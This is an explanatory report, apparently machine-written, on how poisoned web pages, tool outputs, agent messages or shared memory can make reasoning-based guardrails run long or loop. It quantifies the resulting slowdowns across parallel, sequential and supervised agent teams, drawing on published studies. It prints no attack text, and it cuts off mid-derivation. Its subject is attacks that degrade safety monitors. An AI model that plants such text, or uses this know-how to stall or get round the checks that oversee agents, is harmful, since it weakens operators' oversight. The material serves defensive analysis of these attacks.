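# Guardrail delay in multi-agent systems: how one poisoned input slows parallel, sequential and supervised agents

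## Why does an agent have to wait for its safety check?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, to choose actions and carry them out through other software. Many agents can act only after a guardrail approves. A guardrail is a component that inspects a proposed action or message and returns a verdict of allow or block. Each call to the guardrail, from request to verdict, is a check, and the agent waits while it runs. When several agents work together, one slow check can also delay agents that never received the input that slowed it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made most of the direct measurements of this problem in *From Shield to Target*, using text written to slow down the guardrails of web, desktop, coding and multi-agent systems.

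### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop in which it reads something, proposes an action, carries it out and reads the result. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in (a web search, a file read), and execution tools, which change something outside the agent (sending an email, running a command). Retrieval tools let a stranger's text into the loop, and execution tools are the main reason an agent needs a guardrail.

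An agent has to wait because the guardrail checks each proposed action before the agent can take it. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the guardrail receives the proposed action *a* and the agent's trajectory τ, which contains the user's task, everything the agent has read, its memory and its past actions. It returns a written analysis φ and a verdict *v*. If the verdict is "allow", the agent acts. If it is "block", the agent stops or makes a new plan. The agent needs only *v*, but if the guardrail writes φ first, the agent has to wait for the analysis to finish before it gets the verdict.

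The total time for a task is the time spent proposing, checking and carrying out each action. Checking can take a large share of that time even without an attacker. Zhou and colleagues measured about 9.2 seconds of checking per action in a coding agent whose own model also rates the risk of each step. They put a typical task at 15 to 30 actions, so checking takes more than two minutes even for a 15-action task.

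An agent often has to wait for its safety check because many actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The check can overlap with work that is easy to discard. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a mode in which the main model starts composing its answer while the guardrail is still checking the user's request. If the answer is ready first, the system holds it until the check finishes. The wait is then the longer of the two times instead of their sum. A one-second check adds no delay to a four-second answer, but a sixty-second check still means a sixty-second wait. In either case, the toolkit then checks the finished answer.

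### Three kinds of guardrail

What makes one check take milliseconds and another many seconds is mostly the kind of guardrail that performs it.

The simplest kind of check applies fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands or a table of permissions. Its running time depends on the number of rules and the amount of text they scan. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed six guardrails on an agent that performs household tasks in a simulator, and the purely rule-based one registered 0.00 seconds per task. More complex rules take longer. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report that the insecure-code scanner in Meta's open-source guardrail system takes about 60 milliseconds for its quick pass and about 300 for the deeper one.

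A classifier is a trained model that gives the text a score, which a threshold converts into a verdict. Its running time depends on the size of the model and the length of the input, and hardly at all on what the input is about. Meta's PromptGuard 2, which detects attempts to override an agent's instructions, has two versions that take 19 and 92 milliseconds on a passage of 512 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Some classifiers are language models, but they stop after producing a label.

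An LLM-based guardrail usually writes an analysis before it gives its verdict, and the length of that analysis determines most of the guardrail's running time. The model keeps generating until it produces a stop signal or reaches a limit. The text being checked can influence when that happens, and attacks on guardrail delay exploit this.

Whether a guardrail is classed as rule-based or LLM-based is an unreliable guide to how long its check takes. Two of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues class as rule-based hand key steps to an LLM, and they took 7.6 and 22.8 seconds per task, against 0.12 to 0.60 seconds for the fine-tuned classifiers. These are totals for a whole task, and the slowest guardrail checks every small movement, so a single check is shorter. Some LLM-based guardrails never write their analysis down. *CoLaGuard*, the guardrail in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent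 Reasoning* (2026), runs a fixed number of internal steps and then outputs its labels, so its delay does not grow with the length of a written analysis.

The usual reason for using a slow guardrail is that danger often depends on context. Deleting a file, for example, may be what the user asked for, or it may be sabotage. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested their guardrails on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Without a guardrail, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 cut that to 7.5%, and an LLM that audits the agent's reasoning cut it to 2.9%, with "significantly higher latency" and some loss of useful work.

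Reasoning first doesn't help equally in every case, though. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on nine sets of safety examples using F1, a score that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes its reasoning first, averaged 83.95. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which writes none, got 84.50 under a lenient reading of its labels and 82.82 under a strict one. A long analysis may therefore improve accuracy little when the guardrail judges a single exchange of text. The case for it seems stronger when the guardrail has to follow an agent through a chain of actions.

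Operators can also combine different kinds of check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that skips the check for file reads and for edits inside the project. Most other actions go to a model that answers with a single token, and only the actions it flags go to a second, slower check that reasons before answering. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first check flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, so the large majority of them did not have to wait for the second.

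### Tokens and generation time

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide to running OpenAI's models on its cloud, gives the arithmetic:

total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × tokens generated)

The first term covers reading the input, which the model can do largely in parallel. The second grows with every token the model writes. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may cut the wait by about half, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to 5%. The length of a check therefore depends mainly on how much the guardrail writes, so even a short document can cause a long check. The document's own length matters little unless it is enormous.

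The measurements by Liu and colleagues show the pattern across guardrails of different designs.

| Guardrail | Tokens generated up to the verdict | Time to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 3.1 | 29 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B | 7.4 | 38 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.5 | 64 ms |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 54.4 | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 285.2 | 792 ms |

The times are per input, with eight inputs in a batch, so they are better for comparing guardrails than for predicting how long a particular agent will wait. The wait is only roughly proportional to the length of the output because each check also has a fixed startup time. Llama Guard takes about 9 milliseconds per token because its answer is so short that startup takes up most of the time, while GuardReasoner, with its longer output, takes under 3. When the output is long, startup adds little to the total, so ten times as much analysis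 takes roughly ten times as long. The time between tokens can also rise when a server is busy.

An agent that needs only a guardrail's verdict has to wait only for the tokens that come before the verdict. ThinkGuard, for example, gives its verdict first, so the agent can continue while ThinkGuard takes another 1.45 seconds to write an explanation of about 433 tokens.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, with both guardrails run on the same 500 prompts and the same single accelerator. The guardrail that reasons in writing took 0.664 seconds per example, and the one that does not took 0.067. Throughput was 1.5 examples per second with written reasoning and 15 without it. When several agents depend on the same hardware, a long check delays its own agent and also uses up capacity that other agents' checks need.

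### Three workflows for a team of agents

Suppose a user asks a team of agents for a briefing on a company, and one agent, the reader, fetches a document from the web. If the safety check on the reader's message is slow, which agents have to wait depends on how the team passes work around. Zhou and colleagues built three common team arrangements in LangGraph, a software library for connecting agents, and put a NeMo guardrail on the messages between agents. The guardrail's model wrote out its reasoning and then a harmfulness rating.

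In a fan-out, the reader passes the document to several agents that work in parallel, such as a financial, a legal and a technical specialist. A final step usually combines their results once they are all in, as LangChain's *Workflows and agents*, the LangGraph documentation, shows. The experiment had three specialists, each with its own guardrail call on the material from the reader, so one document led to three checks. The specialists don't wait for one another's checks, but the briefing can't be completed until the slowest specialist has finished.

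In a sequential pipeline, each agent starts from the previous agent's output. The reader extracts the facts, an analyst interprets them, a writer drafts the briefing and an editor polishes it. The experiment used four stages, with a check between each stage and the next. Sharing one guardrail across those checks makes little difference within a single run, because only one check runs at a time. It would matter if several pipelines used the same guardrail at once.

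In a supervised system, one agent splits the job into tasks, hands them to workers and collects the results. The reader is one of these workers. Others might search company filings or check the names of directors, without ever opening the web document. In the experiment, four workers shared a single guardrail, which handled their checks one at a time. A long check on the reader's work therefore keeps the other workers waiting for their own checks, an effect known as head-of-line blocking.

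Real systems may place their checks differently. Anthropic runs one check when its coding agent delegates a task to a subagent and another when the results come back. It also checks the subagent's own actions. A supervisor with several subagents therefore has at least two handoff checks for each one.

### Availability against correctness

Most attacks on guardrails try to get a harmful action approved as safe, and researchers measure success by how often that happens. An attack on availability instead tries to increase the time and computation a check uses, so even a correct verdict may arrive too late to be useful.

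Zhou and colleagues write this into their definition of success. They compare the length of the guardrail's analysis with and without the attacker's text, and count the attack as successful if the ratio reaches a chosen threshold ρ:

length of φ with the text ÷ length of φ without it ≥ ρ

Alternatively, an attack on a live system succeeds if the check exceeds the operator's budget for time or output. Neither test depends on the verdict *v*. If a guardrail takes ten minutes to correctly block the reader's document, the safety policy has held, but the team has lost ten minutes and possibly the document. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would record this as a success.

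The attacker in this scenario is what Kim and colleagues call an external adversary, someone who cannot interact with the agent but can alter outside material that the agent may retrieve. They consider this the most constrained of their three kinds of attacker, and also highly realistic. The attacker might publish a web page, contribute a file to a public code repository or send a message that ends up in the workflow. The attacker has no access to the agent or the guardrail, doesn't know the user's task or the guardrail's instructions, and cannot make the agent visit a particular page. From outside, the only signs that the attacker's text has worked are slow responses, timeouts or actions that never go through.

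The outside text also has to reach the guardrail, either directly or through another agent's message. Zhou and colleagues assume a guardrail that inspects the whole trajectory, including everything the agent has fetched. This design is common but not universal. In Anthropic's coding agent, the model that approves actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the contents of the files and pages the agent has read. A separate probe scans those contents for hostile instructions before they enter the agent's context.

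## How much longer can one input make a safety check take?

Some text makes a guardrail that reasons in writing prolong its analysis, which keeps the agent waiting longer. The usual measure is the amplification factor, the ratio of the tokens or time a check uses on a poisoned input (outside content written to make the check run long) to what it uses on a comparable harmless one. When Zhou and colleagues tested guardrails in isolation, the factor ranged from 13 to 63. In teams of agents it averaged about 6, and the worst check took 148 times as long as usual, more than twelve minutes.

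### Guardrails tested on their own

The standalone tests measured only the guardrail's output. Zhou and colleagues had eight language models act as guardrails in situations drawn from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks: ASB (Agent Security Bench), which covers risks such as privacy and financial harm, and AgentHarm, which consists of plainly harmful requests. They tried two versions of the attack on each benchmark, so every model has six results. They compared the number of characters in the guardrail's written analysis with the number in its analysis of a harmless text of the same length, so a document can't raise the factor merely by being long.

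| Model acting as guardrail | Amplification factor (six results) | Longest analysis, in characters | Results that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.5 to 63.4 | 80,803 | 3 |
| TS-Guard-8B | 39.9 to 50.2 | 47,736 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.2 to 33.8 | 56,117 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.5 to 27.7 | 61,981 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.0 to 26.3 | 521,697 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 to 24.4 | 19,987 | 0 |
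| GLM-4.7 | 15.4 to 24.0 | 38,644 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 to 23.9 | 28,872 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues prepared their texts on TS-Guard-8B, but the effect carried over to all seven other models. It also held when they tried two other sets of guardrail instructions on three of the models, with the analysis staying within about a fifth of its length under the original instructions.

The factor alone is a poor guide to how long a check takes. Qwen3.5-9B has a top factor of 26, less than half of DeepSeek's 63, but its longest analysis was more than six times as long as DeepSeek's. This is because Qwen wrote about 20,000 characters even on a harmless text, while DeepSeek wrote about 1,200.

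In 20 of the 48 results, the guardrail looped, repeating itself more than ten times. It would have continued without a generation limit, so the factors for these results depend partly on what that limit was. The highest factor without a loop was 43.8, again from DeepSeek. No other model exceeded about 25 without looping.

The factor for a given model also varies from one system to another. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B have similar factors in the table, but in a separate test on web agents, with a different guardrail design, a single text made GPT-4o-mini generate 39.3 times as many tokens and Qwen3.5-9B only 2.7 times as many. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, generated 4.5 times as many.

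Older methods of slowing down language models barely affected a guardrail. Zhou and colleagues tried six of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku and got factors of 1.11 to 1.20, against 27.7 for their own method. Most of the six were designed for models that answer a user's question, whereas a guardrail tends to treat the same material as something to inspect. The comparison has weaknesses, though they don't come close to explaining a gap of more than twenty times. It covers a single model, and two of the six methods were partial reconstructions because their code was not public. The 27.7 also seems to use a slightly different baseline from the other figures, since dividing the reported lengths gives 31.

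All eight models predate the leading models of December 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and most of the others date from late 2025 or early 2026.

### The test with teams of agents

Zhou and colleagues ran the multi-agent test on the three LangGraph workflows described above. The agents used GPT-4o-mini and worked through 25 tasks in finance, healthcare, law, software development and open-source intelligence (research from public information). The NeMo guardrail that checked their messages used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash.

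The poisoned text entered through a tool's output, a message from one agent to another, memory shared by several agents, or the user's own instruction.

| Entry point | Tokens, average | Tokens, maximum | Time, average | Time, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 9.7× | 115.8× | 10.3× | 106.0× |
| Agent message | 7.2× | 115.2× | 8.0× | 148.2× |
| Shared memory | 4.3× | 40.3× | 3.3× | 27.8× |
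| User instruction | 1.6× | 4.1× | 1.6× | 3.4× |

Tool output has the highest averages and is also the easiest entry point for a stranger to reach, since a fetched web page arrives as tool output. The user's instruction is the hardest to reach and had the least effect. The first row applies to an attacker who can only publish something and hope that an agent reads it.

The slowest check took 730.8 seconds. That was 148.2 times as long as the same check without the poisoned text, which implies a baseline of about 4.9 seconds. This is an ordinary speed for a guardrail that reasons in writing, so an unusually fast baseline doesn't explain the large factor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured a median of about 10 seconds per verdict for one such guardrail, which wrote about 238 tokens each time.

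Time and tokens rise roughly together. For agent messages, the maximum for time is well above the maximum for tokens, and for tool output it is slightly below. Some of this difference is normal for a hosted model, whose speed varies with the load on the service and the length of the text it is processing. The two maxima in the same row may also come from different checks.

### How typical are the large factors?

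The averages are far below the maxima and vary widely by domain. Checks on healthcare tasks used 12.3 times as many tokens on average, open-source intelligence 7.7 times, finance 5.0, software development 2.3 and law 1.3. Even the worst case in law was only 2.8 times.

A few extreme values seem to account for much of this. The maximums for tool output and open-source intelligence are both 115.8, those for agent messages and healthcare are both 115.2, and those for shared memory and finance are both 40.3. These are probably the same three results, counted once by entry point and once by domain.

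It's possible to go a little further. The four entry-point averages have a mean of 5.7, and so do the five domain averages. That is what one would expect if Zhou and colleagues ran every task at every entry point, so that each entry-point average covers 25 results. On that assumption, here is what happens to the average when the single largest result is left out:

- For tool output, it falls from 9.7 to about 5.3.
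- For agent messages, it falls from 7.2 to about 2.7.

These are rough estimates, and the published tables give no medians to check them against. They suggest that a poisoned agent message would usually stretch a five-second check to perhaps ten or fifteen seconds, and occasionally to many minutes. The domain ranking is uncertain for the same reason. Without its largest result, open-source intelligence drops to about 2.0, level with software development, while healthcare stays on top at around 7 and law stays at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues don't establish why, and what looks like five tasks per domain is too few to conclude that legal work is safe.

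Some of the extreme results might have happened without the poisoned text, because models from the same family sometimes fail to stop on their own. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to make loan decisions with no attacker involved. In one condition, 42 of its 252 outputs repeated themselves until they reached the 8,192-token limit, without giving a decision. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same fault in the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but reports that larger models in those families stop much more reliably.

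The guardrail in the LangGraph test, Qwen3.5-Flash, is one of the larger ones. According to Qwen, it is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. The results for user instructions are also evidence against purely spontaneous loops. If the guardrail often looped without being attacked, it should have done so there too, but no value exceeded 4.1. A spontaneous loop could still explain one of the two largest values, and repeated runs of the same tasks would show whether it does.

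### What the maximum factor measures

A guardrail cannot write more than its generation limit allows. That puts a ceiling on the factor, whatever the attacker does:

largest possible factor = generation limit ÷ tokens in a comparable harmless check

In the LangGraph test, the longest checks ran to more than 82,000 tokens and stopped because they hit the token limit. Dividing 82,000 by the largest token factor, 115.8, gives roughly 710 tokens for a normal check. The limit was probably the model's default. Alibaba Cloud's reference page for the model, *qwen3.5-flash*, lists a maximum of 81,920 tokens for reasoning before the answer, and a short verdict would bring the total to just over 82,000. This limit would also explain why the two largest token factors, 115.8 and 115.2, are almost identical.

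If the operator had set the limit at 8,192 tokens instead, the same text could have slowed the same guardrail by a factor of at most about 12, and the slowest check would have taken around a minute, even though the attack itself would be no weaker. The averages would fall by much less than the maximum, because most checks never came near the limit. A lower limit also has a drawback, since a check that stops early may return no verdict.

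*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow down machine-learning systems, likewise argues that across the field, when an output runs to the limit, the slowdown factor depends as much on the system's configuration as on the attack. It cites an older study of machine translation in which 1,370 of 1,455 public models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens. A typical translation needs far fewer, so most of the possible slowdown existed because nobody had lowered the limit.

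Zhou and colleagues' test on desktop agents had a much lower token limit. The guardrail, ShieldAgent, makes three checks on every action and normally writes about 504 tokens across them. Each check was limited to 4,096 tokens, so the total could not have grown by a factor of more than about 24. It grew by a factor of 18.4, with two of the three checks stopping at the limit, and the time per action rose from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds. However, ShieldAgent is trained to stop after a brief analysis, and the researchers had to force it to continue past that point. An outside attacker who can only plant text cannot do this, so the 18.4 figure is better evidence of what the hardware could handle than of what a poisoned document could achieve.

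The choice of harmless baseline can distort a factor just as much. Gu and colleagues point out that the published factor of 286.7 for ReasoningBomb, one of the six older methods that Zhou and colleagues tried, is the length of the model's output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Compared with the output for ordinary questions, the increase was six- to sevenfold. On Claude 3.5 Haiku working as a guardrail, the factor was 1.20. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend matching each attack with harmless inputs on the same model, hardware and settings, and reporting absolute amounts next to the ratio. Seconds per check are usually more useful to an operator than the ratio.

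### When other agents rewrite the text

In a team of agents, outside text often reaches the guardrail only after another agent has summarised or reformatted it. Zhou and colleagues passed their texts through each stage of a pipeline and measured the guardrail's analysis after each one. Agents often removed some of the material that had prolonged the check, which reduces the delay.

Rewriting can also lengthen the guardrail's analysis. In one case, the agent that had fetched the material reformatted it, and the analysis grew from 135 to 20,425 characters. That factor of 151 is higher than any token factor in the table above, but the first analysis was only a sentence or two long. The factor also compares the same material before and after rewriting, with no harmless text involved. At the usual rate of about four characters per token, 20,425 characters come to some 5,000 tokens, a sixteenth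 of what the longest check produced, and would take about 45 seconds at that check's speed.

A summarising agent placed in front of the guardrail is therefore unreliable protection. It is hard to tell from these results how much it helps on average, because Zhou and colleagues expected the rewriting and prepared their texts for it. An attacker who hadn't expected it would probably do worse.

### Replications and newer models

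No other group appears to have repeated either experiment. Gu and colleagues' survey lists the main figures from the original paper but adds no new measurements. The slowdown factors for guardrails in teams of agents therefore come from one research group, one guardrail model and 25 tasks.

Research on newer models has mostly looked at related problems. In *SMTrap*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reason for dozens of minutes by giving them specially prepared questions on OpenAI's own website. But these were questions for the model to answer, and methods of this general kind had almost no effect on a guardrail in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. Whether GPT-5.5 would spend half an hour on a safety check is an open question.

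Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied how often a model runs on when nobody has written a text for that purpose. They fed models short strings of more or less random tokens and estimated the share of strings that led to an output of 20,000 tokens or more:

| Model | Estimated share of strings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% to 99.5% |
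| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning setting | 0.03% |

The ranges reflect different ways of drawing the strings. Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a rate for real use, where nobody sends a model random tokens. The figures do show that models differ enormously in how readily they keep generating text, and that Qwen3.5-9B, one of the eight guardrail models, is among the worst. An operator who chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 would presumably see fewer accidental runaways, but the study didn't test deliberately crafted texts, so there is no basis for expecting the same margin against them.

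The agents themselves can also be slowed down. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) made shopping, email and operating-system agents produce up to ten times as many reasoning tokens while still doing their tasks about as well as before. The agents were built on models such as LLaMA-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, and no guardrail was involved. An operator who sees a long delay in a live system would therefore need to time the agent and its check separately to find the cause.

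*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) comes closest to a test on another safety monitor. In it, OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, rated the risk of each request with a single number. The estimated token budget at the midpoint of its response curve was about 46 for simple harmless requests and about 117 for requests with an adversarial string attached, or about 2.5 times as many. Such strings are normally meant to change a model's answer, and nobody had tuned these to slow it down. The result is therefore a reference point for how much longer a check may take on hostile text that isn't aimed at delay.

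## What happens when a poisoned document goes to several agents at once?

When one agent passes a poisoned document to several others, the guardrail may have to check it separately for each recipient, repeating the same long analysis. The total amount of checking then grows with the number of recipients, but the user's wait doesn't have to, because checks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one.

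In the fan-out that Zhou and colleagues tested, one document triggered three checks, one for each specialist. The published tables report the slowdown by entry point and subject area, not by workflow, so the best way to estimate the delay in a fan-out is to calculate it from the times for single checks.

### Total work and completion time

Suppose *N* agents each need a check that takes *L* seconds. Together the checks use *N* × *L* seconds of guardrail time. All the verdicts arrive after *L* seconds if every agent has its own guardrail, but the last arrives after *N* × *L* seconds if one guardrail runs the checks one at a time.

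The table shows this calculation for three specialists, using five seconds for a normal check and 730 seconds for the slowest check in the experiment.

| Checks | Total guardrail time | Last verdict, separate guardrails | Last verdict, one guardrail in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three normal | 15 s | 5 s | 15 s |
| One slow, two normal | 740 s | 730 s (12 min) | 740 s (12 min) |
| Three slow | 2,190 s | 730 s (12 min) | 2,190 s (37 min) |

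Separate guardrails save 24 minutes when the poisoned document slows all three checks, but only ten seconds when it slows just one.

With three slow checks, the amplification factor is 146 in both designs, since 730 is 146 times 5 and 2,190 is 146 times 15. An operator who looked only at this factor would miss the extra 24 minutes.

The bottom row shows a bad case, and the 730-second check may have occurred in a different workflow. On average, poisoned tool output made checks take about 10 times as long, so a five-second check would take about 50 seconds. Three of these checks would finish after about 50 seconds if each agent had its own guardrail, and after about 150 seconds if one guardrail ran them in turn.

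Both designs use the same amount of computation. Three checks that each ran to the limit of about 82,000 tokens would generate about 246,000 tokens, compared with about 2,100 for three normal checks. Separate guardrails also need enough hardware to run all three checks at once. If they call the same busy model service, they may still slow one another down.

### Waiting at the join

A join is the point where a workflow waits for its parallel branches. In the briefing example, the join is the final step, which combines the specialists' findings.

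LangGraph, the library used in the experiment, runs a workflow in rounds called super-steps, and agents working in parallel belong to the same round. According to LangChain, the software runs them until all have finished, one has failed or a timeout is reached, and only then makes their results available to the next round. If each specialist's check is part of its step, one long check delays the next round.

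A slow check on one agent can delay more than the final step. In an example from LangChain's guide, branches B and C run in parallel, and B has a follow-up task that doesn't depend on C. The printed output shows that the follow-up still starts only after C has finished. Similarly, a financial specialist in the briefing team could have to wait for the legal specialist's check before starting a second task. For branches of different lengths, the guide also describes a "deferred" step, which waits until every pending task in the workflow is done.

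A failure can hold back finished work too. If one branch raises an error, LangGraph applies none of the results from that round. A workflow that saves its progress can keep the successful results and rerun only the failed branch, but if that branch failed because a check timed out, the rerun may have to process the same poisoned text again.

Waiting for every branch is common outside LangGraph as well. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts several subagents and waits for all of them to finish before continuing. According to Anthropic, this simplified coordination, but one subagent that was still searching could block the entire system. A subagent stuck in a safety check would presumably have the same effect.

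A slow branch doesn't always delay the job, though. Gu and colleagues argue that the harm from a slower model depends partly on its share of the critical path (the chain of steps that determines when the job finishes) and on how much slack the system has. Slack can absorb a delay in one branch, but not a delay in all of them. Suppose the financial, legal and technical specialists need 90, 60 and 40 seconds for their own work after a five-second check. The financial branch finishes last, after 95 seconds. If only the technical specialist's check grows to 50 seconds, that branch finishes after 90 seconds and the briefing is still on time. If all three checks grow to 50 seconds, the financial branch takes 140 seconds and the briefing is 45 seconds late.

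Some joins continue as soon as the first result arrives. LlamaIndex, another library for building agents, has a setting that does this while the other tasks keep running, so the workflow finishes sooner but saves no computation. A similar join in Pydantic's agent library cancels the remaining tasks. Taking the first result works when the branches are competing attempts at the same task, but it is little use for a briefing that needs all three specialists. Even with competing attempts, it helps only if at least one branch gets a quick guardrail verdict.

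### Delays with a common cause

Engineers have long known that fan-out makes occasional slowness more noticeable. If each check has a probability *p* of being slow, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* is slow is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 3% for three checks and 39% for fifty. This is a reasonable model when the cause of the slowness is unrelated to the other checks, such as a brief fault on one server.

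Copies of one document are different because the text itself causes the delay. In the extreme case, either all the checks are slow or none are. If *p* is still 1%, the chance that at least one of three checks is slow falls from about 3% to 1%, but the chance that all three are slow rises from one in a million to one in a hundred.

A poisoned document also changes *p*. Slow checks may be rare across all of a team's work but likely once the reader has fetched a document written to cause them. The 1% that an operator measures on ordinary traffic would then underestimate *p* for that run.

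The usual remedy for a slow server is to send the late request to a second server and use whichever answer comes first. The second server will probably be quicker if the first was merely busy, but the remedy works badly when the text is causing the delay. The second guardrail receives the same text and may well take just as long, and the operator pays for both.

It is uncertain how closely the delays match in a real fan-out. Zhou and colleagues call the three guardrail evaluations independent, but they mean that the calls are separate, so the delays may still be correlated. All three specialists depend on what the reader sends, so if the reader rewrites the document in a way that lengthens the analysis, it may do so for all of them. The delays could still differ, because a language model's output usually involves some chance and a check may include instructions or context that vary between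 specialists.

The results for tool output give a rough idea of how much this matters. If there were 25 of them, as the published averages suggest, then apparently one, or 4%, ran to the token limit. Suppose each specialist's check has that 4% chance:

- If the three outcomes are independent, there is about an 11.5% chance that at least one check runs to the limit. Usually it would be only one, and separate guardrails would save almost nothing.
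- If the outcomes always match, the chance is 4%, but all three checks run to the limit together. Separate guardrails would then cut the wait by two thirds.

When one guardrail runs the three checks in turn, the average time to the last verdict is the sum of their average times in both cases. Running the same poisoned document through a fan-out many times, and recording each specialist's check separately, would show which case is closer to what happens in practice.

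A document can also reach several agents without anyone sending it to them. Anthropic found that when its lead agent gave short, vague instructions, subagents sometimes ran exactly the same searches. In one case, two of them duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Agents that run the same search may open the same poisoned page, so dividing work poorly can cause several slow checks instead of one.

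### Several checks inside one guardrail

A poisoned document can also fan out inside the guardrail. ShieldAgent, the guardrail in Zhou and colleagues' desktop test, makes three checks on each action. The grounding check tests whether the action's target is really on the screen, the action check compares the action with the safety policy, and the state check tests whether the result would be safe. Each check receives the full text of what the agent has observed, so one piece of planted text reaches all three.

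ShieldAgent normally writes about 168 tokens per check. The three checks contributed very unequally to the increase in the test:

| Check | Tokens in the test | Increase over 168 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 4,096 (limit) | 24× |
| Action | 1,092 | 6.5× |
| State | 4,096 (limit) | 24× |
| All three | 9,284 | 18.4× |

Zhou and colleagues describe the design as a threefold multiplier for the attacker. That is right for the total checking time, since one planted text slows three checks. The amplification factor doesn't triple, because the normal checking time already includes three checks. The overall factor of 18.4 is the average of the three separate factors.

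The same planted text can also affect different checks quite differently. The action check produced about a quarter as much text as the other two, even though all three received the same observation. The difference presumably came from each check's instructions.

If ShieldAgent made its three checks one after another, running them in parallel would shorten the wait. At the average speed in the test, the longest check would take about 79 seconds, so the verdict would arrive in less than half the 178.6 seconds that all three took together. The checks would still use the same number of tokens.

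The researchers got these long outputs only by forcing ShieldAgent to continue past its normal stopping point, which an outside attacker cannot do. They conclude that its training to be brief makes it resistant to planted text, so the three checks would probably multiply a much smaller delay in an outsider's attack.

The two layers of fan-out multiply. If three specialists each had a guardrail that makes three checks, one document would cause nine checks.

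### Branches that create more branches

A specialist may itself split its task among several helpers and pass the document on to them. The amount of checking then multiplies with each level of branching, while the shortest possible wait only adds up. If every agent passes the document to *b* others, and this happens *d* times in a row, the number of checks is:

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

With separate guardrails, checks on the same level can run at the same time, but each level has to wait for the one before it. If there are *d* levels and each check takes *L* seconds, the last verdict arrives after *d* × *L* seconds, plus the agents' working time. A single guardrail that runs the checks one at a time needs *L* seconds for every check.

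The table shows the result when every agent passes the document to three others and every check takes 730 seconds.

| Levels of branching | Checks | Last verdict, separate guardrails | Last verdict, one guardrail in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 min | 37 min |
| 2 | 12 | 24 min | 2.4 hours |
| 3 | 39 | 37 min | 7.9 hours |

Zhou and colleagues tested only one level of branching, and deeper cases are less likely to turn out this badly. Helpers often receive a narrow task instead of the whole document, and agents that summarise or reformat the text may remove whatever made the check run long. The problem grows from level to level only if each poisoned copy leads, on average, to more than one new copy that can still slow a check. If each leads to three new copies and half of them can still slow a check, the average is 1.5 and the problem keeps growing. If only a quarter can, the average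 is 0.75 and the problem dies out after a few levels.

Software limits may not stop the growth. LangGraph lets a workflow decide while it is running how many parallel branches to create, such as one for each item in a list. According to LangChain, LangGraph's "recursion limit" counts super-steps, and parallel branches share a super-step. A thousand branches in the same super-step therefore use only one of the 10,007 allowed by default. To limit how many checks a document can cause, an operator also needs to limit the number of branches.

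Agents can also create far more branches than a task needs. Anthropic's lead agent normally started three to five subagents in parallel, but early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple question. If 50 agents received the same document and each check took 730 seconds, the checks would use about ten hours of guardrail time in total. If each agent had its own guardrail, the checks would run at the same time and finish in about 12 minutes. Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent for simple fact-finding and two to four for a direct comparison. The rules were meant to avoid wasted effort, but they also reduce the number of checks that one poisoned document can cause.

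## How does the delay add up when agents work in sequence?

In a sequential pipeline, the next agent can't start until the check finishes, so every extra second of checking adds a second to the run. Gu and colleagues describe extra work as additive in sequential chains and potentially multiplicative in branching workflows. The whole run slows down by a smaller factor than its checks do, because the agents' own work takes as long as before.

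### From one check to the whole run

Let *T* be the normal running time, *f* the share of that time spent on checks, and *A* the factor by which the checks slow down. The agents' own work takes (1 − *f*)*T* and stays the same. The checks normally take *fT*, and under attack they take *AfT*. Adding the two and dividing by *T* gives:

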